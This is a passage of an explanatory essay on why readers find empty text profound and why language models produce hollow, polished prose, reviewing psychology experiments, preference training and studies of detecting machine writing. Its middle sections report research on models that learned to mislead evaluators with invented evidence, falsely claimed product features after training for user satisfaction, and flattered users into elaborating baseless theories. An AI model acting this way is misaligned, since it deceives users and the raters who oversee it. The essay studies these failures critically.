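Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate good and bad explanations, some of which contained irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Novices and students rated bad explanations higher when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience, but experts did not. Experts also found good explanations less satisfying when it was included.

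The effect has held up for written explanations in many replications by other researchers. In a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, Bennett and McLaughlin found a mild but reliable effect, which varied a good deal between studies. For pictures of brains, however, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) found a combined effect close to zero in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, which covered ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. An early experiment had suggested that such pictures make an article more credible.

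Väth and colleagues report ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, collected in class from 2008 to 2022. Each student rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (from −0.04 to 0.07). These students had some scientific training and saw only one item, so the result is weak evidence against the original 2008 study. In the team's preregistered online study of 430 people, adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise, as in the original study.

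Readers may be responding to any mention of the brain rather than to jargon. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that Weisberg and colleagues later found that any reference to the brain had the effect, with or without technical terms. When participants compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* groups this with similar habits, such as preferring longer explanations and ones that give a phenomenon an empty label. Several experiments have controlled for length, so length alone does not explain the neuroscience effect.

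### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked whether mathematics has a similar appeal. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people there admired equations too readily. In the study, 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk users who said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, read the abstracts of two respected papers and scored the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the job prospects of former prisoners.

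One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with a sentence that Eriksson had adapted from a paper on reaction times. The added sentence contained an equation, described as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

On average, participants scored the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. The effect depended on what they had studied:

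| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Participants who had read over a hundred research reports were no less swayed by the equation. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training cannot judge an equation critically, but did not test participants' mathematical skills, and the fields differ in other ways too. Overall, the equation raised ratings by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and this result comes from a single experiment with one equation. The pattern across fields is more believable because it resembles the neuroscience results, but the figure for medicine is based on so few people that it could easily be due to chance.

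### Profound titles on abstract art

In the first study of *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2019), 200 students at the University of Waterloo rated the profundity of 142 abstract images that an assistant had made with semi-random drawing tools. About half of the images had titles that a program had assembled from words common in the art world. On a scale from 1 to 5, the titled images averaged 2.60 and the untitled ones 2.31 (*d* = 0.43).

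Study 2 added plain titles about shape or colour, such as "Objects in Tint", because any title might suggest that someone had put effort into a picture. The 218 students rated images with plain titles 2.33, about the same as untitled images (2.30), and images with profound-sounding titles 2.68. Study 3 extended the comparison to pictures from the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Profound-sounding titles raised their ratings from 2.76 to 2.99, and plain titles again did not raise them.

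Turpin and colleagues also replicated the basic effect in a separate study, so it appears to be stable, at least among Waterloo students. The cause is less certain. The students in Study 2 rated the random titles by themselves at 3.49, well above the pictures, so they may have rated each picture and title as one work and averaged the two. Turpin and colleagues did not include titles that artists had chosen to express something. Such titles might have worked as well or better, in which case the effect would come from profound-sounding language in general, whether or not it is empty.

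### The guru effect

None of these experiments attributed the added material to an impressive author. In *The Guru Effect*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2010) argues that obscurity, which hurts most writers, can help those with authority. He observes that readers of intellectual gurus often judge profound what they have failed to grasp, and traces this to ordinary habits of trust and interpretation. We usually assume that people we respect have something worthwhile to say, so if we cannot find it, we suppose that we are unable to understand it.

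An example with invented numbers shows that this inference can be reasonable. Suppose a reader expects 75% of a respected thinker's statements to be plain sense, 20% to be deep and 5% to be empty. The reader fails to understand 10% of the plain statements, 90% of the deep ones and all the empty ones. Out of 1,000 statements, that makes 75 plain ones, 180 deep ones and 50 empty ones, or 305 in total. A statement the reader cannot understand therefore has a 59% chance of being deep (180 out of 305), up from 20%, and a 16% chance of being empty, up from 5%.

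The same calculation gives a different result for an author the reader distrusts. If the reader expects 45% plain sense, 5% depth and 50% emptiness, failing to understand a statement raises the chance of depth only to 8%, but the chance of emptiness to 85%. However, the reader's trust in an author may be mistaken. Sperber argues that admiration can grow unchecked across a whole population. If readers respect a thinker because others do, and those others also admired what they could not follow, a large following adds little evidence that anyone has understood the thinker.

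Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested whether a source's authority sways judgement among 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each participant read two three-sentence passages from the New Age Bullshit Generator. One appeared on a chalkboard of equations, beside a photograph of a man in a suit introduced as an authority in particle physics. The other appeared against a purple galaxy, beside a man in robes introduced as a spiritual authority. The researchers varied which passage went with which man.

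Participants in every country found the nonsense more credible when it came from the scientist than when it came from the guru, by an average of 0.70 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.83 points when the researchers used only the first passage each person saw, so it did not depend on participants comparing the two men. The researchers had predicted no overall difference, because they expected religious people to favour the guru and other people the scientist. Religious participants also favoured the scientist, but by less.

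Seventy-six percent of participants rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. Hoogeveen and colleagues caution against reading this as mass gullibility. The typical answer was the midpoint, which may have meant "I can't tell", and participants had no incentive to be accurate.

The experiment is strong evidence that the source matters when readers cannot judge the content. It does not fully test Sperber's claim, because it did not include a clear statement for comparison. Readers may have found the scientist credible despite the obscurity, and might have rated a clear statement even higher. The experiment also had no anonymous version, so distrust of gurus could explain part of the gap. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another experiment that did include an anonymous version, and there, attaching a famous name such as Aristotle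 or the Dalai Lama made pseudo-profound sentences seem more profound.

Oppenheimer's experiment with Descartes comes closer to testing whether obscurity itself can help a respected author, and its result goes against Sperber. Complex wording lowered the ratings even when students knew they were reading Descartes. But each of the four groups had only about ten students, and the simpler translation already averaged 6.5 out of 7, which left obscurity little room to raise the rating. The passage was also difficult but not incomprehensible, so the students could probably see that the wording made it hard to read.

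### Can both findings be true?

The findings about ease and obscurity conflict less than they appear to. Oppenheimer made the wording harder and tried to keep the content the same, whereas the experiments on neuroscience, mathematics and art added something to the original material and left the rest almost unchanged. The addition did not have to be difficult to read. The sentence about the frontal lobe, for example, is quite easy to read but explains nothing. Readers could therefore prefer simple wording and still be impressed by an irrelevant reference to the brain.

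Readers may also expect serious writing to be hard to read. *Academic jibberish* cites a 1988 study by Nell in which undergraduates, librarians and lecturers in English literature all tended to rate harder passages higher for literary merit. This is only a correlation, and the harder passages may well have been better.

A more ambitious explanation is that the outcome depends on whom readers blame for their difficulty. They blame the author when a sentence is clumsy, but when it is smooth and the concepts are unfamiliar, they blame themselves and assume the author knows more than they do. The low-toner experiment supports the general idea that blame matters, because readers who could blame the printer did not hold the difficulty against the author. The results on expertise also fit this explanation, because people with little training have more reason to doubt themselves.

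But the idea that readers blame themselves when they meet unfamiliar concepts is conjecture. None of these experiments asked readers why they had failed to understand a text or whom they blamed. A simpler explanation for the results on expertise is that non-experts treat a brain region or an equation as a *quality signal*, a visible feature from which they infer the quality of the work. They could do this without noticing that they had failed to understand anything.

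For neuroscience, self-blame seems less likely than the simpler explanation that readers apparently felt the irrelevant sentence had helped. Bennett and McLaughlin found stronger effects when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they had understood it than when they rated how convincing it was. People who blame themselves for not understanding should report understanding less. Self-blame is more plausible for Eriksson's equation, since undefined symbols are unlikely to make a sociologist feel that things are clearer.

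To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary wording and concepts separately, then ask readers how much they understood and why. If the explanation is right, clumsy wording should make readers think less of the author, while unfamiliar concepts in smooth sentences should make them doubt themselves and think more highly of the text.

A language model can easily combine smooth wording with unfamiliar concepts. It might write, "The coupling term absorbs the residual drift, so the system remains stable." The sentence is short and grammatical, and a specialist could write something similar about a real system. But if the surrounding text never explains what is coupled to what, or what is drifting, the sentence makes no definite claim. A reader who does not know the field may assume that the explanation is common knowledge there. Smooth wording and technical content each tend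 to raise ratings, so together they may raise them further, but the experiments described here did not test this.

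## Why do language models write text that sounds deeper than it is?

A language model picks up the form of serious writing more easily than its substance, because form is more regular and raters can judge it more quickly. Developers rarely intend this, but it follows from training models to predict text and then to produce responses people approve of. In long conversations, users' questions add to the problem.

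### Prediction and the form of a genre

Medical abstracts usually contain some background, the method, some numbers and a cautious conclusion, and much of the wording recurs from paper to paper. After "These results suggest", a model might assign a probability of 80% to "that", for a penalty of about 0.2. But if the abstract reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 7 points, the earlier text doesn't determine the number, so the model can only spread its probability over plausible values. If it gives 10% to each of ten numbers, the penalty is 2.3. Further training can make the model nearly certain of the stock phrases, but it can't remove the uncertainty about a number that came from an experiment.

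When a language model writes an abstract from scratch, it picks a plausible number, so the abstract reports a result that nobody obtained. It can also write a convincing citation, with an author, title and year, for a paper that does not exist. Hedges, definitions and section headings are even easier to imitate. For example, "Further research is needed" fits almost any conclusion, whether or not the author has a particular uncertainty in mind.

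A text is empty when it has the form of an argument but doesn't make one. This is a different fault from being false, as when a text includes an invented number. For example, philosophy papers often raise an objection and answer it, so a model can write a paragraph that begins "One might object" and ends by restating the original thesis in new words. Someone reading quickly may mistake the restatement for a reply because it appears where a reply should be.

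A model trained only to predict text continues whatever kind of document it receives, so it does not favour hollow text over sound text. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of the request "chili recipe", which such a model might continue with a recipe, or with a list of other recipes and a page number, as on a cooking website. Prediction therefore explains how hollow text can look right, but not why chatbots so often sound grander than the average human writer.

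### What raters reward

Preference training can reward polished wording over sound content when raters can seldom check the content. In an example with invented numbers, raters compare a sound answer in plain wording with a hollow answer in polished wording. Raters who can check the content always choose the sound answer, while those who can't go by the wording and choose the polished answer 73% of the time.

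If raters can check one comparison in five, the sound answer wins all of those and 27% of the rest, or about 42% in total. The hollow answer wins the other 58%, which gives it a lead of about 0.34 points under the usual formula for turning preferences into scores. The sound answer would win a majority only if raters could check nearly a third of the comparisons.

An answer that is both sound and polished would do best, beating the polished but hollow one 60% of the time, so this kind of training does not penalise substance. But a model can polish its wording on every question, including those where it has nothing substantial to say, and the polish raises its score each time.

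Readers do seem to respond to polish in this way. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared professional fact-checks of false claims with articles by three older models. Automated measures suggested that the models' articles made less use of evidence. Yet when 99 people compared pairs of articles without knowing that any were machine-written, about 62% favoured the models' articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. Participants liked their focus, neutral tone and professional look. The human articles may not have been typical, because the researchers matched lengths by using ones of 250 to 400 words, while the average human fact-check had 765.

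Specialists also like polished writing, but may not trust it more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked GPT-3.5 to improve passages from papers on language processing, and 20 researchers in the field compared 200 of the rewritten passages with the originals. They tended to find the new versions clearer (*d* = 0.38) and more exciting (0.26), but the difference in trustworthiness was small (0.10) and not statistically significant. The model often removed references, so some of the clearer versions probably gave readers fewer sources to check.

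### Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After the training, evaluators approved more of the answers (by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers scored answers in training) and more of the programs (by 14.3 points), but the answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before the training. The arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing.

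Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this result. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually lacked the passage it needed. The program that scored its answers did not receive the story. When they fixed these faults in one of the three experiments, training made the answers more accurate, but they did not repeat the tests on people. The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that they had withheld the story from the scoring program on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long text.

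The criticism makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary preference training, but it also shows how closely the experiment matched the invented example above. A scoring program without access to the story can reward an argument only for how it sounds, and the training produced arguments that sounded better. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

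### The Bullshit Index

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure indifference to truth directly. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with what it treats as likely. For each statement, *p* is the probability the model gives to its being true in a multiple-choice question, which the researchers call the model's internal belief. The other number, *y*, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between *p* and *y*:

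r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average *p* of the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average for those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and q is the share of statements it asserts.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely statements and denies the two unlikely ones, the average probability is 0.85 for the asserted statements (μ₁) and 0.15 for the denied ones (μ₀). The standard deviation of all four (σ) is about 0.354, so r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If the model instead asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the others, both averages are 0.5, so r is 0 and the index is 1. A systematic liar, which asserts only what it treats as unlikely, also has an index of 0.01, because r is then −0.99. This agrees with Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters. A model that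 is sincerely wrong can also have a low index.

The index cannot detect empty sentences, because they make no definite claim to which the model could assign a probability. Liang and colleagues therefore also counted four kinds of misleading language. The table shows the increases they report after preference training in one of their tests, a simulated shop.

| Category | Example | Increase after training |
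|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: attractive wording without substance | Praising a used car for its "style, charm, and adventure" | 39.8% |
| Paltering: true statements that mislead | Mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk | 57.8% |
| Weasel words: vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | Saying that studies suggest a product may help in some cases | 26.8% |
| Unverified claims: confident assertions without evidence | Saying that drones greatly shorten delivery times, with no figures | 55.6% |

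Only empty rhetoric closely resembles pseudo-profound text. Paltering and unverified claims usually have a clear meaning, and a reader with the right information could judge them. Weasel words can weaken a claim until almost nothing would count against it, which makes it nearly empty.

The simulated shop comes from Marketplace, a dataset of 1,200 scenarios in which the assistant has a list of product features and the customer can see only the prices. The researchers also wrote BullshitEval, which has 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, such as car salesperson or financial adviser. Their third dataset, Political Neutrality, contains prompts about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

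Liang and colleagues studied preference training by testing two small Llama models from Meta before and after training for user satisfaction. In the shop, a customer asked for a certain feature, and the researchers varied the information about the cheapest product in the assistant's list. When the list left the feature out, the newer model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. From the multiple-choice answers, the researchers concluded that the model had become less likely to report the facts, but not much more confused about them.

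All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in the other two datasets, but by much less, between 4.1% and 9.9%. Paltering was associated with worse purchases, and this link nearly doubled in strength after training. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect on how well customers chose, either before or after training. Customers can apparently ignore hollow praise more easily than selective truths. This may not be true of people reading an essay, who have no price or product to compare with the words.

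The researchers also tested several larger models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, increased empty rhetoric and paltering. For GPT-4o-mini, the increases were 20.9% and 11.5%. Most models used fewer weasel words, while the effect on unverified claims varied. Empty rhetoric and paltering may have increased because reasoning about a sales task helps a model sell, but the researchers did not test this. Instructions to serve both the user and a company with its own interests increased all four kinds of misleading language. In political answers, weasel words were the most common kind.

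Chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed the index. It was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, so it had little room to rise. These two scores may exaggerate the models' indifference, because the researchers calculated them only from scenarios with bad news about the product. If a model gives nearly the same probability in every such scenario, its beliefs vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

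The counts of misleading language are less reliable than the results on false claims. A language model, o3-mini, labelled the misleading language, and the people who checked its labels barely agreed with one another (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model matched the majority of them in 70% to 90% of cases, but a majority means little when opinions are this divided. False claims about a product are easier to establish because the researchers had the list of features. The results on false claims are good evidence that training for immediate satisfaction can make a small model less truthful when customers can't check its answers. They don't show how large the effect is in current commercial models, whose developers also train them in other ways.

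### How model prose differs from human prose

Corpus studies, which count words and grammatical features in large collections of text, show how the later stages of training change style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human authors had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. These are clauses built on an "-ing" verb, such as the end of "The plan failed, revealing deep divisions". It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". It used the word "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts.

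Versions of Llama 3 trained only to predict text used most of these features at close to human rates, but the versions trained further as assistants did not. So the dense style comes mainly from the later training. That training includes more than preference training, and companies do not publish the details.

More recent work has found the same habits in other models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports more participial clauses and nominalisations in the output of seven open models, across nearly every kind of text it compared. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found both features more often in models' statistics reports than in writing by students or experts, so the models were not just writing like experts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that three models made human essays more impersonal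 when editing them, increasing adjectives by 57% to 90% and reducing pronouns by 40% to 60%. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer models trained as assistants than in older models without that training. A survey, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), cautions that models can differ a great deal and that relatively few studies compare them.

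The newest models' writing has also become harder to read in some ways. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. All nine used more unusual word combinations than human writers did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need living ones, as in "this asymmetry bites". Earlier research links such features to slower or more difficult reading, but Clark and colleagues did not test readers.

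Another explanation, which does not involve raters, is that training may reward correct answers in mathematics and programming without penalising difficult wording, while limits on length favour compressed language. Clark and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a small model to turn data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model began to leave out optional words such as "that", including in some constructions the training had not covered. That this also explains the style of much larger models is still a hypothesis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features of difficult writing, so the tendency is at least reversible.

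None of these corpus studies measured whether the texts made definite claims or supported them. Some of the features can help hide the lack of a claim, while others affect only style.

| Feature | Example | Bearing on emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Participial clause | "…, highlighting the value of coordination" | Can add a conclusion without an argument |
| Nominalisation | "The optimisation of engagement" | Can leave out who does what |
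| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The framework listens" | Can leave unclear what literally happens |
| Favourite words | "Tapestry", "intricate" | Style only |
| Long words and extra adjectives | "Utilise" for "use" | Style only |
| Omitted "that" | "The house they built" | Style only |

The sentence "The clinic merged two teams, reducing waiting times and highlighting the value of coordination" claims that the clinic merged two teams, that the merger reduced waiting times, and that this shows the value of coordination. The grammar makes the last claim look like part of the event, so a reader may not notice that it needs evidence. The sentence still has content, and a person could have written it, so the participle "highlighting" is only a reason to examine the claim that follows it.

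### How a conversation turns an idea into a framework

A single vague answer does limited harm, but over a long conversation such answers can add up to a whole theory. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* attributes this to two abilities that models gain from training. Learning to predict text makes them good at inferring from small clues what sort of person is writing, and later training makes them good at producing replies that people like. Together, these let a model fit its replies to what a particular user hopes to hear. The essay quotes a user who had treated the chatbot as conscious, as a kind of hypothesis, and later recognised that leading questions had produced leading replies.

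An invented example shows how this could happen with a scientific idea. A user asks whether memories might attract one another as planets do. The wording suggests that the user likes the idea, so the model calls it insightful and names it "memory gravity". The user then asks how strong the attraction is. In a physics paper, the answer would be an equation, so the model adapts Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and calls *m* "emotional mass" and *r* "semantic distance". When the user asks about depression, the model adds a section on "gravitational collapse".

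Each reply fits the conversation so far. The model generates it from text that already contains a name for the theory, an equation and praise, so the model is more likely to develop the theory further than to abandon it. Yet nobody has explained how to measure emotional mass. The equation predicts nothing, and the theory would be just as plausible if memories repelled one another.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), another LessWrong essay, lists common signs of this situation. The conversation has usually lasted more than eight turns, or the chatbot remembers earlier ones. The model has often written code or expressed the idea mathematically. The user has not published peer-reviewed research in the area. The theory is often about physics, mathematics, computing or consciousness, and may combine several of these. New terminology is common, as are words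 such as "recursive", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence". The model may also assure users that they are not crazy, or tell them that their doubts show the idea is valid. That last reply is especially harmful because it makes users more confident when their doubts should lead them to check the idea.

Praise from such a model carries almost no information. Suppose that 1% of users' theories are good, and that the model praises 98% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. Praise then raises the chance that a theory is good only from 1% to 1.03%. In the terms psychologists use for readers, the model has high receptivity and almost no sensitivity. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* adds that asking for "brutally honest" criticism may not help, since a critic that attacks everything is no more informative than one that praises everything.

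Both essays describe a plausible mechanism, but their evidence is mostly personal experience and users' reports. They do not show how often it happens, or how many of these users would have developed a similar theory without a chatbot. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* also accepts that a model's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

### Proofs and guesses in late 2026

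That concession matters more now than it did in 2025. In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

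Polished wording doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof, so training a model with one rewards a proof's content rather than its style. Developers have no comparable program for checking an essay on consciousness or the meaning of history, so they rely much more on the approval of human or automated raters, who may be unable to check the essay's claims. As a result, a model that writes excellent proofs may still write hollow essays.

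Even on plain factual questions, leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The settings differed, so the figures are not an exact ranking.

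These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59%, it answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines the remaining 12 or so. The rates also measure false answers, not empty ones. But they show that a capable model need not answer confidently every time it doesn't know the answer.

Scoring rules may explain some of the difference. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing is always worthwhile. If a wrong answer instead loses half a point, the same guess loses 0.425 points on average, and a model trained under that rule would score better by answering "I don't know."

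## Can people and models tell empty machine prose from sound work?

Most experiments with human readers have tested whether they can recognise that a machine wrote a text, which is a different ability from recognising that a text has no content. Evidence on whether readers can recognise empty text is indirect, because no published experiment appears to have given them empty prose from a language model beside matched, meaningful prose.

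Spotting machine-written essays can be very different from spotting empty ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. An editor receives 100 essays, 60 from models and 40 from people. Thirty of the models' essays and ten of the people's are empty. If the editor spots and rejects every machine-written essay, that removes 30 of the 40 empty essays, but also 30 of the 60 sound ones. A quarter of the remaining essays are still empty.

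### Who recognises machine writing?

People who often write with chatbots can be very good at spotting machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to label short non-fiction articles as human or machine-written. The human articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. The four freelancers who did not use models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but misjudged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The five who often wrote or edited with models caught 92.7% and misjudged about 4% of the human articles.

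These five also judged four more sets of 60 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased or written to sound human. Across all five sets, their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Individual readers were less reliable. One identified only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those it had written to sound human.

To identify machine-written articles, the experts relied mostly on words that models overuse, such as "crucial", and on formulaic structure, including vague, optimistic endings. A vague ending is a fault of content, but an accurate article can also end with a platitude. Russell and colleagues measured how well the experts recognised an article's origin and did not assess whether the articles had substance.

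Most readers have had no practice at telling machine text from human text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages continued the same text, but the original author wrote one and GPT-4o wrote the other. Participants picked the human passage 55.4% of the time without feedback, and 65.1% of the time when told the right answer after each pair.

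Many of the errors arose because participants tended to assume that the passage that was easier to read was the human one. They found the machine's passage easier in about 70% of pairs, so anyone who always relied on this assumption would have been right only about 30% of the time. Feedback weakened the assumption but did not remove it. Among participants who received no feedback, those who felt most certain were wrong more often than right.

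How often participants used AI made no difference in the Czech study. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but both results could be right because the studies' conditions differed. The Czech researchers asked about AI use of any kind, while the American experts had worked on models' prose as writers and editors. The Czech passages were also much shorter, and the researchers did not pool the votes of several readers.

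In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked participants to rate each news fragment on two scales, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Across 2,318 judgements, human and machine-written fragments received nearly the same origin ratings (*d* = 0.04), and none of the six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, was easier to recognise than the others.

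This is a weak test of whether people can tell the difference, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, leaving few human ones for comparison. The reported numbers also conflict, since 1,054 participants judging at least five fragments each, as the paper states, would have made more than 5,000 judgements. The two scales are still better than a single choice between "real" and "fake", which would confuse who or what wrote a fragment with whether it is true. Neither scale measures emptiness, and a fragment that makes no definite claim has no obvious place on the second.

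### Specialists and research abstracts

Specialists might be expected to do better with writing from their own field. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 readers with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. They read abstracts from papers that predate ChatGPT. Each abstract existed in its original form, in a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model), and in a version the same model wrote from the rest of the paper.

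About half of the readers had to guess which kind of abstract they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, and chance would give about 33. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully machine-written abstracts and mistook 20 for purely human work.

The readers' comments address content more directly. Akpinar and colleagues grouped 22 remarks about the fully machine-written abstracts under "empty technicality", meaning technical vocabulary that hides a lack of substance. But they also counted 19 complaints about missing numbers in the human abstracts and 28 about gaps in the edited ones, so readers found substance lacking in all three kinds. Nobody checked these complaints against the papers, and an abstract without numbers may be a poor summary of solid research.

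Having to guess the origin also seems to have changed what readers paid attention to. Those who were guessing looked for signs such as tone and grammatical mistakes, while readers who knew the origin wrote more about evidence and results. One guesser praised a machine-written abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher, and another blamed a model for a human author's complicated phrases. Trying to identify the author may leave readers with less attention for the argument. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because a model did much of the sorting of these comments, with human checks.

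In Miletić and Falk's pilot, 20 language-technology researchers found GPT-3.5's revisions clearer than the originals but not significantly more trustworthy. They also rated the revisions as slightly more authentic (*d* = 0.12). Authenticity meant feeling connected to the author and finding the author genuine. In interviews afterwards, five of the researchers were mostly negative about model-assisted writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it. The pilot measured the experience of reading, and the model had revised passages that already had content, so the ratings can't show whether these researchers would have noticed if the content were missing.

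Akpinar and colleagues also describe a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers often judged AI-assisted submissions to be more polished but less substantive. The reviewers may have been right, but they also often misidentified which submissions had involved AI and gave less credit to those they suspected. Suspicion may therefore explain part of why they found the submissions less substantive.

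### What an "AI-written" label does

A label changes what readers believe about a text's origin but not the text itself, so any change in ratings comes from their attitude to that origin. In most of the experiments that Akpinar and colleagues review, a label that mentions AI lowers ratings. Zhu and colleagues found that people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI". Parshakov and colleagues found that participants preferred AI-written answers until they learned their source. In all 13 of Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. Rae found no change in trust in the text itself, but readers thought its creator was less qualified and believed that less effort had gone into it.

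The abstracts experiment seems to point the other way, because readers who knew the origin gave higher ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human abstracts was 0.38 when readers had to guess the origin and 0.78 when they knew it. For edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. For fully machine-written abstracts, they were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.54, though only the second was statistically significant. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust even in the machine-written abstracts. A more cautious reading is that disclosure increased trust when it told readers that a person had written at least the first draft.

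Readers also chose a favourite among the three versions of each abstract. Of those who knew the origins, 55% chose the version written by a human and edited by a machine, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference. Readers were apparently drawn more to the idea of a human author with a machine editor than to the prose itself.

### The case of *Hypnocracy*

In January 2025, the Italian publisher Tlon released *Hypnocracy*, a book about Donald Trump, Elon Musk and power in the digital age, supposedly written by Jianwei Xun. According to ISPR's *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* (2025), a profile on an academic website described Xun as a philosopher born in Hong Kong who had studied in Dublin and advised global institutions.

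Many readers took the book seriously. *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (2026), an article in a philosophy journal, calls it an immediate bestseller, although it had sold only about 5,000 copies in three languages by the time of the exposure. Sereno reviewed it for an academic journal and presented hypnocracy as a radical development of older forms of social control. La Voz's *Un filósofo considerado autor del libro del año no existe* reports that other analysts cited the book, mainly because they found the concept valuable.

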